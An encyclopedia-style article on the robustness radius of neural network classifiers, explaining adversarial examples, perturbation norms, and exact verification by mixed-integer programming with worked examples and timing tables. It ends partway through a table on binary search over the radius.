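# Maximum resilience of neural networks: how large a perturbation a classifier can absorb, and how that is measured

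## Classifiers, perturbations and the robustness radius

The maximum resilience of a neural network classifier is the size of the largest change to its input that is certain not to alter its decision. A network that classifies a scanned digit as a 5 will still do so if a few pixels turn slightly darker, but large enough changes to enough pixels will make it classify the digit as something else. Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017) introduced the name in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* for an engineering purpose. A manufacturer who knows how much sensor error a classifier tolerates can design the sensors and the classifier separately. The paper's bound covers all inputs that a network classifies confidently. Most researchers measure resilience for one input at a time, and usually call this the robustness radius. Control theorists have long used a similar measure, the stability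 radius, which is the size of the smallest change to a system's parameters that makes the system unstable.

### From an input to a decision

A classifier takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and computes one score (or logit) for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Many networks then turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, scores of −1, 2 and 3 become probabilities of about 0.013, 0.265 and 0.721. Softmax never changes the order of the classes, so the scores are enough to determine the prediction. The margin is the predicted class's score minus the highest score of any other class, which in this example is 3 − 2 = 1. If a change to the input reduces the margin to zero, the predicted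 class is tied with another.

A series of layers computes the scores. Each layer takes weighted sums of its inputs, adds a constant to each sum and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, though the last layer usually omits the nonlinear function. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which computes max(0, z). The ReLU is active when z is positive and outputs z; otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero.

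A network small enough to work through by hand makes this concrete. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, two ReLUs and two classes:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- score of class A = 2
- score of class B = 2·h1 + h2

A constant score for class A is unusual but harmless, since only the difference between the scores affects the decision. For the input (0, 0.5), the first sum is −0.5, so h1 = 0, and the second is 0.5, so h2 = 0.5. Class B scores 0.5, and the classifier chooses A by a margin of 1.5.

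Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, give each ReLU a true-or-false variable that records whether it is active. The full list of these values is the activation pattern. At (0, 0.5) the pattern is "h1 inactive, h2 active", and while it holds, B's score is x1 + x2. If both ReLUs are active, B's score is 2(x1 − x2) + (x1 + x2) = 3·x1 − x2. The network is linear for any fixed pattern, and these linear pieces meet along the lines where one of the sums is zero. Two ReLUs allow four patterns and n ReLUs allow as many as 2ⁿ, which causes most of the difficulty in computing a radius.

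### The size of a change

A perturbation is a list of changes, one for each input, and a norm measures its size as a single number. Most of the literature uses one of three norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. For the perturbation (0.3, −0.4), they give 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7.

The ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 sizes of a perturbation are close when there are two inputs, but they can differ widely when there are many. Consider an image of 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. A change of 0.1 to every pixel has size 0.1 in ℓ∞, 2.8 in ℓ2 and 78.4 in ℓ1. Changing one pixel from black to white has size 1 in all three. The first change is therefore a tenth the size of the second in ℓ∞ but about 78 times its size in ℓ1.

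Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats the norm as part of a robustness specification and grants that neither ℓ∞ nor ℓ2 models human perception perfectly. In practice, the choice of norm is partly convention. For CIFAR, a collection of small labelled photographs, the most common setting is an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, or eight steps on the 0–255 brightness scale, according to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026). Cheng and colleagues' figures use the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of absolute changes.

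### Adversarial examples

Interest in the robustness radius of neural networks goes back largely to *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They had expected a network that recognises objects well to tolerate tiny changes to an image, because such changes do not normally alter what the image shows. To test this, they took an image, picked a wrong class, and searched for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that would produce that class while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. The search was approximate, but it succeeded for every sample on every network they studied, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals. The image-recognition network AlexNet, for example, labelled unrelated pictures as ostriches after changes with an average distortion of about 0.0065. They used the term "adversarial examples" for inputs that are close to a correctly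 classified one but that the network classifies differently.

Random noise does much less damage than an adversarial perturbation of the same size. Szegedy and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units on the MNIST set of handwritten digits, and measured distortion as the root mean square change per pixel. Adversarial perturbations with an average distortion of 0.058 reduced the network's accuracy to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, about five times as large, caused errors on only 5% of the images. Adversarial examples occupy pockets of the input space that random sampling rarely hits, so a network can pass many tests with noisy inputs and still have a very small robustness radius.

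Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call robustness to norm-limited perturbations "largely unsolved to this day", even though they regard it as a toy problem compared with securing a language model.

### The radius at one input

Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, turned the search for a smallest perturbation into a definition. Fix a classifier f, an input x and a norm. Call f robust at x for size ε if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x. The robustness radius is then

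r*(x) = inf { ε ≥ 0 : f is not robust at x for size ε }.

The infimum (inf) of a set of numbers is the greatest number that no member of the set falls below. If the set has a smallest member, the infimum is that member.

This number equals the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation, inf { ‖δ‖ : f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) }. If some δ changes the decision, then f is not robust for size ‖δ‖, so r* is at most ‖δ‖. This holds for every such δ. Conversely, if f is not robust for some size ε, then some δ no larger than ε changes the decision, so the size of the smallest perturbation is at most ε. Each quantity is therefore at most the other, so they are equal.

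The definition uses an infimum rather than a minimum because of ties. In the example network, A and B both score exactly 2 on some inputs. If the classifier assigns ties to A, then B wins only just beyond those inputs, and a slightly smaller perturbation can always be found that still changes the class to B. There is therefore no smallest one, but the infimum is the same whichever class gets the tie. The same problem arises in programs that search for adversarial examples. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) found in *DeepFool* that their search often stopped exactly on the boundary, so they lengthened the final perturbation by 2% to cross it.

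The robustness radius is measured against the network's own prediction, not the correct label, so a misclassified input can have a large radius if only a large perturbation would change the prediction. The radius also depends on which inputs are permitted. Szegedy and colleagues accepted only perturbed images with valid pixel values. A restriction like this can increase the radius or leave it unchanged, but cannot reduce it. The example network has no such restriction and accepts any pair of real numbers.

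This quantity has several names. Bastani and colleagues call it pointwise robustness, Elsaleh and colleagues call it the local robustness radius, and Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) call it the minimum adversarial distortion in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*. "Local" means that the radius is defined for a single input. In *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) contrast local robustness with global robustness, which concerns changes to a whole population of inputs.

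### Adversarial frequency and severity

Users of a classifier usually want a measure of robustness that covers more than one input. Bastani and colleagues proposed two, both based on a threshold ε beyond which adversarial examples no longer matter. The adversarial frequency is the probability that an input drawn from the data has a radius of at most ε. The adversarial severity is the average radius among those inputs. To estimate both, one computes the radius of each input in a test set, then takes the fraction of radii that are at most ε and the average of those radii. For images with pixel values from 0 to 255, Bastani and colleagues set ε to 20 in the ℓ∞ norm.

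Suppose five test images have radii of 4, 6, 17, 30 and 45. With ε = 20, the frequency is 3/5 and the severity is (4 + 6 + 17)/3 = 9. A lower severity is worse because the adversarial examples lie closer to the images. If retraining raises the third radius from 17 to 22 and leaves the others unchanged, the frequency improves to 2/5 but the severity falls to 5, which looks worse even though no image has become easier to attack. Bastani and colleagues treat frequency as more important and use severity to compare networks with similar frequencies, which seems the only safe way to use it.

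Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues summarize robustness by dividing each ℓ2 radius by the input's ℓ2 norm and averaging over all the data, so a few very resilient inputs can mask many fragile ones. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* defines robust accuracy as the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation of size up to ε. Robust accuracy cannot exceed one minus the adversarial frequency, and it is lower whenever the network gives some images the same wrong label under every such perturbation.

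### The radius of a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, the radius has an exact formula. Let A be the predicted class and B the only other class. The margin is m(x) = w·x + b, where w is the difference between the two classes' weights. A perturbation δ changes the margin to m(x) + w·δ, so the classifier no longer favors A once w·δ falls to −m(x). The radius therefore depends on how far a perturbation of size ε can lower w·δ.

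In ℓ∞ each input may move by up to ε independently. The most damaging choice moves every input by the full ε against the sign of its weight, and the margin drops by ε(|w1| + … + |wn|), which is ε times the ℓ1 norm of w. In ℓ1 the inputs share a single budget, and the most damaging choice spends all of it on the input with the largest weight, for a drop of ε·max|wi|. In ℓ2 the best direction is straight against w, and the drop is ε times the length of w. Hölder's inequality, |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖q·‖δ‖p with 1/p + 1/q = 1, guarantees that no other choice does better. Setting the drop equal to the margin gives

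r*(x) = m(x) / ‖w‖q.

The norm in the denominator is the dual of the norm that measures the perturbation, so it is ℓ1 for ℓ∞ perturbations, ℓ∞ for ℓ1 perturbations, and ℓ2 for ℓ2 perturbations.

With more than two classes, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compute this quotient for each class other than the predicted one and take the smallest as the radius. The class that gives the smallest quotient is not always the one with the second-highest score. For example, a class that scores 1 below the predicted class is at distance 1 if the weight difference has dual norm 1, while a class that scores 1.5 below is at distance only 0.5 if the dual norm is 3.

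The formula also explains much of what puzzled people about adversarial examples. If a classifier gives each of 784 pixels a weight of 0.01 and the margin is 0.5, flipping one pixel from black to white moves the margin by just 0.01. But the ℓ1 norm of the weights is 7.84, so the ℓ∞ radius is 0.5/7.84, or about 0.064, and a barely visible change to every pixel is enough to change the classification. Zhao considers this accumulation of many weak effects the cleanest explanation of why adversarial examples are more than numerical accidents. If this is right, purely linear classifiers should also be fragile, and Szegedy and colleagues found that they were. A lightly regularised linear classifier for digits reached zero accuracy at an average distortion of 0.062, compared with 0.058 for the network with two hidden layers. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) notes that many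 readers nevertheless took the results as evidence of a flaw specific to deep networks.

### Exact radii of the example network

A ReLU network is linear within each activation pattern, so the formula applies one pattern at a time. In the example network's starting pattern, the margin is 2 − x1 − x2, with weights (−1, −1). From the input (0, 0.5), the formula gives an ℓ∞ distance of 1.5/2 = 0.75.

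That is too large to be the radius. If x1 goes up while x2 goes down, the first ReLU switches on and B's score starts to climb faster. With both ReLUs active, the margin is 2 − 3·x1 + x2. This expression equals 2.5 at the starting input, and the absolute weights add up to 4, so the distance is 2.5/4 = 0.625. The expression is valid only where both ReLUs are active, so one has to check the point it leads to, x1 = 0.625 and x2 = −0.125. The two sums there are 0.75 and 0.5, so both ReLUs are active, and B scores 2·0.75 + 0.5 = 2, the same as A.

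The table gives the distance from (0, 0.5) to the nearest input in each pattern on which B draws level.

| Active ReLUs | Score of B | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h2 only (starting pattern) | x1 + x2 | 0.75 | 1.061 | 1.5 |
| both | 3·x1 − x2 | 0.625 | 0.791 | 0.833 |
| h1 only | 2·x1 − 2·x2 | 1 | 1.118 | 1.5 |
| neither | 0 | never | never | never |

The radius in each norm is the smallest entry in that norm's column: 0.625 in ℓ∞, about 0.791 in ℓ2 and about 0.833 in ℓ1. The nearest point is different in each norm. In ℓ∞ both inputs change by the same amount, in ℓ2 the nearest point is (0.75, 0.25), and in ℓ1 only x1 changes, to about 0.833.

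A radius is therefore meaningful only when its norm is specified. The statement that this network withstands any perturbation of size 0.7 at this input is true in ℓ2 and ℓ1 but false in ℓ∞. Converting the figures afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because the choice of norm can change which of two classifiers is more robust. Suppose two linear classifiers both have a margin of 1, with weight differences (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). In ℓ∞ their radii are 1 and 0.833, so the first is more robust. In ℓ1 their radii are 1 and 1.667, so the second is more robust.

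One can also fix the perturbation size ε and find the smallest margin within that distance of the input. Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, call this the worst-case margin. For the example network in ℓ∞, it is 0.5 at ε = 0.5 and reaches zero at ε = 0.625. As long as it is positive, no perturbation up to size ε changes the decision. The robustness radius is the ε at which this margin reaches zero, which is the distance from the input to the decision boundary.

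### Bounds from below and above

Checking every activation pattern is easy with two ReLUs but infeasible with thousands, so researchers often bound the radius instead of computing it exactly. A proof that no perturbation of size up to ε changes the decision shows that r* is at least ε, and such an ε is called a certified radius. A single input on which the decision changes shows that r* is at most the distance to that input.

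Both are easy to produce for the example network. If each input moves by at most 0.25 from (0, 0.5), x1 − x2 cannot rise above zero, so the first ReLU stays inactive, and x1 + x2 cannot rise above 1. Class B then scores at most 1 and A still wins, so 0.25 is a certified radius in ℓ∞. The input (0.7, −0.2) gives an upper bound of 0.7, its ℓ∞ distance from (0, 0.5), because B scores 2·0.9 + 0.5 = 2.3 there and wins. The radius is therefore between 0.25 and 0.7, and its true value is 0.625.

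When a search for adversarial examples finds nothing, the network may be robust or the search may have been poor, and Zhao stresses that only a certificate can tell these apart. A failed proof isn't evidence of fragility either, because the argument may have been too crude. The proof above stops working soon after 0.25, when the first ReLU can switch on, although the decision is safe for more than twice that distance. Weng and colleagues point out that zero is always a valid lower bound on r*, so a certified radius is useful only if it is reasonably close to r* and can be computed in a reasonable time.

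## Computing the radius exactly with mixed-integer programming

The exact radius of the example network came from listing its four activation patterns and solving a linear problem for each. A mixed-integer program (MIP) is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and it can cover all the patterns at once. The network's weighted sums become linear constraints, each ReLU's choice between active and inactive becomes a variable with the value 0 or 1, and the size of the perturbation is the quantity to minimise. A general-purpose solver then searches the patterns and can often rule out many of them without examining each one.

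### One binary variable per ReLU

Let z be the weighted sum that enters a ReLU and h the output, so that h = max(0, z). Cheng and colleagues encode this with the big-M method, a standard device in optimisation. It needs a binary variable b and a constant M so large that z always lies between −M and M. Four constraints are enough:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ z + (1 − b)·M
- h ≤ b·M

The encoding is exact for both possible values of b. If b = 1, the third constraint becomes h ≤ z, which together with h ≥ z gives h = z. Since h ≥ 0, z is not negative, so h = max(0, z). If b = 0, the fourth constraint becomes h ≤ 0, which together with h ≥ 0 gives h = 0. Since h ≥ z, z is not positive, so again h = max(0, z).

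The constraints must also allow every input-output pair of the ReLU. Setting b = 1 when z is positive and b = 0 otherwise satisfies them, because M is chosen so that z lies between −M and M. When z = 0, both values of b work. Cheng and colleagues overlook this in a lemma, but the error is harmless because h is 0 either way. Their two additional constraints, which tie b to the sign of z, follow from the four above.

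With these constraints on every ReLU, each solution of the program corresponds to a real computation of the network, provided that M is a valid bound. In the example network, M = 0.6 is too small. It would cap both hidden outputs at 0.6 and class B's score at 1.8, so the solver would wrongly report that no perturbation of any size lets B win.

### The perturbation and the change of class

The size of a perturbation involves absolute values, which are not linear. For the ℓ1 norm, Cheng and colleagues give each input change δi an extra variable ei, with ei ≥ δi and ei ≥ −δi, and minimise the sum of the ei. The constraints allow ei to exceed |δi|, but the two are equal at the minimum. For ℓ∞, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, minimise a single variable that is at least as large as every δi and every −δi. For ℓ2 they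 minimise the sum of squares, which requires a solver that accepts quadratic objectives. None of the norms needs additional binary variables.

The program must also require that the predicted class m loses. With two classes, one constraint does this: the other class's score must be at least m's. With more classes, Cheng and colleagues add a binary variable cj for each rival class j and require

score of j ≥ score of m − M·(1 − cj), with the cj adding up to at least k.

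The constraint requires class j to score at least as high as m when cj = 1, and the large M makes it hold automatically when cj = 0. Setting k = 1 gives the ordinary robustness radius. Cheng and colleagues set k = 2 in their experiments, so their queries test whether two other classes can score at least as high as m, which is harder to achieve than a change of label. The cj are unnecessary if one solves a separate program for each rival class and keeps the smallest answer, as Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) do in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*.

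These constraints compare scores, and a user may prefer to speak of probabilities. The exponentials in softmax do not fit into a linear program, but a ratio of probabilities does. Suppose class m must be at least α times as probable as class j. Both probabilities have the same denominator, so it cancels and leaves exp(score of m) ≥ α·exp(score of j). Taking logarithms gives

score of m ≥ ln α + score of j,

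which is linear. With α = 2, for example, m must lead by at least 0.693. A condition such as "m has probability at least 0.9" depends on the sum of all the exponentials and has no such linear form. Cheng and colleagues need only ratios, which define the confident inputs in their network-wide bound, so they leave out the softmax layer altogether.

### Max-pooling and arctangent units

Many image classifiers contain max-pooling units, which output the largest of several inputs, often four. Cheng and colleagues split a maximum of four into three maxima of two and use three binary variables for each, nine in all. Tjeng and colleagues first remove inputs that can never be the largest, then use one binary variable aᵢ per remaining input and require the aᵢ to add up to 1. The output must be at least as large as every input and, where aᵢ = 1, no larger than input i. The identity max(p, q) = q + ReLU(p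 − q) can also turn a maximum of four into three ReLUs, which need three binary variables.

The arctangent, a smooth function that some older networks use instead of the ReLU, has no exact encoding of this kind. Cheng and colleagues approximate arctan(z) for z between −1 and 1 by (π/4)·z + 0.273·z·(1 − |z|), with an error of less than 0.0038. For larger |z|, they use the fact that arctan(z) and arctan(1/z) add up to π/2, or to −π/2 if z is negative. The squares and products in these formulas make the constraints quadratic and the program slower to solve.

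Because of the approximation error, the program computes a certified radius, which is a lower bound on the true one. The program lets each arctangent unit output any value within the error band, so it allows every true behaviour of the network and some that the network cannot produce. The minimum over this larger set is at most the true radius. The error bands of successive layers can add up and loosen the bound.

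### The example network as a program

For the input (0, 0.5) and the ℓ∞ norm, the program for the example network is to minimise t subject to

- −t ≤ x1 ≤ t and −t ≤ x2 − 0.5 ≤ t
- t ≤ 0.7
- z1 = x1 − x2 and z2 = x1 + x2
- the four ReLU constraints for z1, h1 and b1, and again for z2, h2 and b2
- 2·h1 + h2 ≥ 2

The program limits t to at most 0.7 because choosing M requires bounded inputs, and the adversarial example (0.7, −0.2) already shows that the radius is at most 0.7. Under this limit, x1 lies between −0.7 and 0.7, and x2 between −0.2 and 1.2. Interval arithmetic bounds each sum by using the smallest or largest value of each term. This gives z1 a minimum of −0.7 − 1.2 = −1.9 and a maximum of 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9. The range for z2 is −0.9 to 1.9, so M = 1.9 is large enough for both ReLUs.

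The binary variables have four settings. With b1 = b2 = 0, B scores 0 and cannot win. With only b2 = 1, B needs x1 + x2 ≥ 2, which requires t = 0.75, above the limit. With only b1 = 1, B needs z1 ≥ 1, but z1 cannot exceed 0.9. With both equal to 1, B needs 3·x1 − x2 ≥ 2, which first becomes possible at t = 0.625. This is the radius found earlier, and the solver also returns the point where B ties, (0.625, −0.125).

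### Why a large M slows the solver

With 200 ReLUs there are 2²⁰⁰ settings of the binary variables, too many to try one by one, so MIP solvers use branch and bound. They first relax the problem by letting each binary variable take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear program that is quick to solve. Its optimum cannot exceed the true minimum, because every solution to the original problem is still allowed. The solver then picks one binary variable and solves two problems in the same way, one with the variable fixed at 0 and one with it fixed at 1. If the relaxed optimum of a branch is at least as large as the smallest perturbation found so far, the solver discards the branch and every setting in it.

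How much it can discard depends on M. Adding the two upper bounds on h cancels b and gives 2h ≤ z + M, so a relaxed ReLU can output as much as (z + M)/2. At the unperturbed input of the example network, z1 = −0.5 and z2 = 0.5. With M = 1.9, the relaxed h1 can reach 0.7 and the relaxed h2 can reach 1.2, for a score of 2.6. B therefore already wins in the relaxation at t = 0, so the relaxation gives no information about the radius. With M = 10,000, each relaxed output could be about 5,000.

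Cheng and colleagues therefore compute a separate M for each neuron by passing intervals through the network layer by layer, which they call dataflow analysis. If a neuron's interval lies entirely on one side of zero, its ReLU is always active or always inactive and needs no binary variable. Only ReLUs whose intervals contain both signs, called unstable, need one. In the example network, neither ReLU can switch within 0.25 of (0, 0.5), so the problem reduces to an ordinary linear program.

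Intervals are quick to compute but become loose in deeper layers, because each step treats the neurons before it as independent. For changes of up to 0.7, they allow h1 = 0.9 and h2 = 1.9 at the same time, which gives B a score of 3.7. The true maximum is 2.3, because h1 is largest when x2 is low and h2 is largest when x2 is high.

### Cheng and colleagues' heuristics and timings

Cheng and colleagues propose three ways to speed up the search. The first tightens some of the intervals by solving a small MIP for each neuron that covers, for example, the last two layers instead of only one. These small problems are independent, so a computer can solve them in parallel. The second makes the solver branch first on neurons in early layers, since those influence all the later ones. The third applies to their network-wide bound, for which the input is unknown. They find one confidently classified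 input, solve the much easier problem for that input alone, and give the result to the solver as a starting solution.

Tjeng and colleagues rightly argue that the small MIPs give correct bounds even if the solver is stopped early, although others warn that it must finish. While maximising z, the solver keeps both the best value found so far and a proven upper bound on the maximum, which is valid whenever the solver stops.

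To measure the effect, Cheng and colleagues tested whether a perturbation below a threshold δ could change the predicted class of individual inputs. They used IBM's CPLEX solver with 12 threads and a one-hour limit. The table shows some of their solving times, in seconds, for MNIST networks with two or four hidden layers of 50 neurons.

| Hidden layers | Class | δ | Perturbation exists? | M = 10,000 | M from intervals | With tighter bounds and branching order |
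|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.075 | no | 477.8 | 186.8 | 35.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.025 | no | 516.8 | 763.9 | 40.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.05 | yes | 0.5 | 0.3 | 328.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.075 | yes | 0.3 | 0.4 | 151.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.05 | no | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | 65.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.05 | yes | over 3,600 | 261.4 | 3,197.6 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.05 | unknown | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 |

The heuristics quickly solved some queries that had previously timed out. On the network with four hidden layers, one query that had reached the one-hour limit took 65.5 seconds. But other queries that had taken less than a second became hundreds of times slower, and two of the 20 MNIST queries remained unsolved under every setting.

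The heuristics helped mainly when no perturbation existed. They were faster than plain intervals on 10 of the 12 queries where the solver proved this, but slower on all six queries where a perturbation did exist. This makes sense, because a proof has to rule out every branch and benefits from tight bounds throughout, whereas a search can stop at the first perturbation it finds. It therefore seems better to look for an adversarial example with a quick method first, and to compute tight bounds only if that finds none. Cheng and colleagues timed the tighter bounds and the branching order only together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

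Intervals alone sped up only one of the five queries that had taken more than 100 seconds but finished with M = 10,000, though they also let another query finish that had timed out. Tjeng and colleagues say that Cheng and colleagues computed their intervals for the full range of inputs, not for the small region around the image in question. This probably limited the benefit, because many ReLUs that are fixed near that image would be treated as unstable.

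Branch and bound also suits parallel computing, because different processors can work on different branches. Cheng and colleagues timed single-input queries at δ = 0.01 on a network with 200 hidden neurons, using between 8 and 64 threads. Adding threads helped considerably up to 32, especially on slow queries, but 64 threads were no faster than 32. On some larger problems, such as a network with 400 hidden neurons, the gains continued past 32 threads. Parallel computing can divide the running time by at most the number of processors, while each extra unstable ReLU can double it.

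### Tighter bounds around each input

Tjeng and colleagues built a verifier on the same encoding and reached much larger networks. Their main changes all concern the bounds.

A tighter encoding replaces the single constant M with a separate lower bound l and upper bound u on z, so the last two ReLU constraints become h ≤ z − l·(1 − b) and h ≤ u·b. In the example network, using the ranges −1.9 to 0.9 and −0.9 to 1.9 lowers the relaxed outputs at the unperturbed input from 0.7 and 1.2 to 0.45 and 0.95. B's relaxed score is then 1.85, below the required 2, and the relaxed optimum rises from 0 to about 0.11. Fixing b1 = 0 now limits B's score to 1.9, so the solver discards that branch immediately. Fixing b1 = 1 raises the optimum to about 0.51, and then fixing b2 = 1 raises it to the exact value of 0.625.

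They also compute the bounds only for inputs within the permitted distance of the image. They tighten each bound only while doing so can still help, a method they call progressive tightening. They start with interval arithmetic and stop there if it shows that a ReLU is always active or always inactive. Otherwise they solve a linear program for a tighter bound. In the first layer they use only interval arithmetic, because the inputs vary independently and the intervals are already exact.

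To see what each change contributes, they removed one at a time and measured the average time per image needed to determine whether the network withstood ℓ∞ perturbations of size 0.1. The network was a convolutional MNIST classifier with 4,804 ReLUs.

| Change removed | Mean time (s) | Mean branches explored | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.52 | 1.91 | 0% |
| Progressive tightening | 7.77 | 1.91 | 0% |
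| Bounds restricted to the region around the image | 57.96 | 649.63 | 0.47% |
| Separate lower and upper bounds | 4,598.15 | 1,279.06 | 3.00% |

The 57.96 seconds excludes about an hour spent once on computing bounds that are reused for every image. In the last row, computing the bounds took all but 133 seconds, so a symmetric M slows verification well before the main search begins. Tjeng and colleagues conclude that their verifier would be several orders of magnitude faster than that of Cheng and colleagues, but they inferred this from a single network and had no access to the older code.

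They did compare their times with published ones for Reluplex, an earlier complete verifier, which always reaches the right answer given enough time and exact arithmetic. On small MNIST networks with the ℓ∞ norm, their method found minimum adversarial distortions two to three orders of magnitude faster. Exact values also made it possible to judge faster methods that compute only a lower bound on the radius. The best ℓ∞ lower bound was less than half the true radius, so a network robust to changes of 0.1 would have been certified only up to about 0.05.

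### Exact results for whole test sets

On the convolutional network, the verifier determined whether each test image was robust at ε = 0.1. It found that 4.38% were not robust and proved that the rest were. Earlier bounds put the non-robust share between 4.11%, from a strong attack, and 5.82%, from a certificate. The 4.38% includes the 1.89% of images that the network misclassified without any perturbation, so about 2.5% were correctly classified but not robust. Verifying the whole test set took about ten hours on eight processors, comparable to the time taken to train the network on one graphics card.

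The number of ReLUs in a network was a poor predictor of how hard it was for the solver. The table compares four networks, the first three on MNIST at ε = 0.1 and the last on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The last column gives a range for networks where the solver ran out of time on some images.

| Network | ReLUs | Unstable, on average | Mean time (s) | Images not robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, trained to have provable bounds | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 | 4.38% |
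| Same architecture, trained on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 135.7 | 4.21–7.21% |
| One hidden layer, trained with another type of provable bound | 500 | 298 | 312.4 | 14.36–30.81% |
| Residual network, trained to have provable bounds | 107,496 | 1,906 | 15.2 | 77.29–77.60% |

The network with 500 ReLUs took about 20 times as long per image as the one with 107,496. In the large network, more than 98% of the ReLUs were provably stable around a typical image, so they needed no binary variable. The bounds also ruled out about seven of the nine rival classes before the search began, but none in the small network.

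The result for the large network was a record for a complete verifier, but the network misclassified 72.93% of the unperturbed CIFAR-10 test images, and for those images the answer is immediate. Tjeng and colleagues showed that exact verification can scale when training has made most ReLUs stable, but they did not show this for an accurate network of that size.

How easily a network can be verified also depends partly on things other than its robustness. In the 500-ReLU network, many weights were close to zero. Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of weights in the first layer and 25% in the second to zero, and rescaled the rest. The average verification time fell from 312 to 70 seconds, and the upper limit on the share of non-robust images fell from 30.81% to 18.26%. Test error barely changed, from 4.18% to 4.22%. The lower limit rose slightly, from 14.36% to 15.03%, so the altered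 network was probably no more robust than the original, even though it was easier to verify.

The solver also affects whether the result is exact. Tjeng and colleagues obtained the exact 4.38% for the convolutional network with the commercial solver Gurobi. With the open-source solver GLPK, almost 4% of the images timed out, so the result was a range from 3.50% to 7.30%.

### Mixed-integer programming in 2025 and 2026

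In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) cite speed-ups of three to six orders of magnitude in general MIP solvers since the early 2000s, from better algorithms and hardware combined. They still put the limit of pure MIP verification at networks with a few thousand ReLUs. The network with 107,496 ReLUs is less of an exception than its size suggests, because fewer than 2,000 of them were unstable.

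The relaxation is part of the difficulty. Separate bounds l and u give the tightest possible relaxation when z is treated only as a number in a range, but the relaxation can be loose because z is a weighted sum of inputs that have their own ranges. At (0.7, 1.2), a corner of the permitted region in the example network, z1 is −0.5 and the true output is 0, but the relaxed constraints allow 0.45. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2019) gives a formulation that removes this slack for a single ReLU with one binary variable, but needs exponentially many constraints. An alternative formulation instead adds variables in proportion to the number of inputs. Vidal and Ferry note that it can still be slower in practice, because the program is larger and its relaxation can combine activation patterns of different neurons that never occur together.

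The leading verifiers therefore no longer pass the whole network to a MIP solver. According to Vidal and Ferry, all the top tools in recent editions of the field's annual competition combine branch and bound with faster ways of computing bounds, many of which run on graphics processors. These tools still use the MIP encoding, and *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), a method for accelerating them, describes the MIP formulation as the root of many verification algorithms. Some verifiers also use cuts from MIP solvers. A cut is an extra constraint that removes false solutions of the relaxation without removing any true one, and it can capture how several neurons depend on each other.

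Computing the exact radius is slow but still worthwhile on small networks. Troxell and colleagues compute exact ℓ∞ radii by MIP and use them to test other verifiers. Researchers also use the encoding for problems other than finding the robustness radius. Vidal and Ferry describe one system that searches for two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as sex, but receive different decisions. Another repairs an unfair network by solving a MIP for changes to the weights of its last layer.

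In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) asked whether the hardest verification problems depend on finely tuned weights, in which case a little random noise in the weights would make them easy. His proof turns a logic puzzle, in which each condition involves three true-or-false variables, into a network with one hidden layer and four ReLUs per condition. The network's maximum output gives the smallest number of conditions that must fail. To check this construction, he solved a big-M mixed-integer program for each of 18 random puzzles, with networks of 72 to 188 ReLUs, and found the predicted maximum to within 10⁻¹⁴.

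The theorem shows that no exact verifier runs in expected polynomial time on all networks, even after random noise is added to every weight, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check also has a fast randomised algorithm, which most computer scientists doubt. Soltanalian's networks are worst cases built for the proof, and he does not claim that typical trained networks are as hard to verify.

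## Computing the radius by case splitting and repeated yes-or-no queries

A mixed-integer program can directly minimise the size of a perturbation that changes the decision. Most specialised verifiers instead take a radius ε and check whether any input within ε of x changes the decision. Each yes-or-no answer bounds r* on one side only, so measuring r* takes a series of queries.

### Binary search over the radius

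A network that is robust at x for size ε is also robust for every smaller size, so the answer changes only once as ε grows. Elsaleh and colleagues close in on that point by binary search:

1. Take a lower bound L at which the verifier has proved robustness and an upper bound U at which it has found an adversarial example.
2. Query the midpoint of L and U.
3. If the verifier proves robustness there, move L up to the midpoint.
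4. If it finds an adversarial example, move U down to that example's distance from x, which may be less than the midpoint.
5. Stop when U − L is at most a chosen precision δ, or when time runs out, and report both bounds.

Each conclusive answer at least halves the gap, so ten of them shrink a gap of 1 to less than 0.001.

For the example network at (0, 0.5), a proof and an adversarial example have already given the ℓ∞ bounds 0.25 and 0.7. The search could continue like this:

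| Radius queried | Answer | L | U |
|---|---|---|---|
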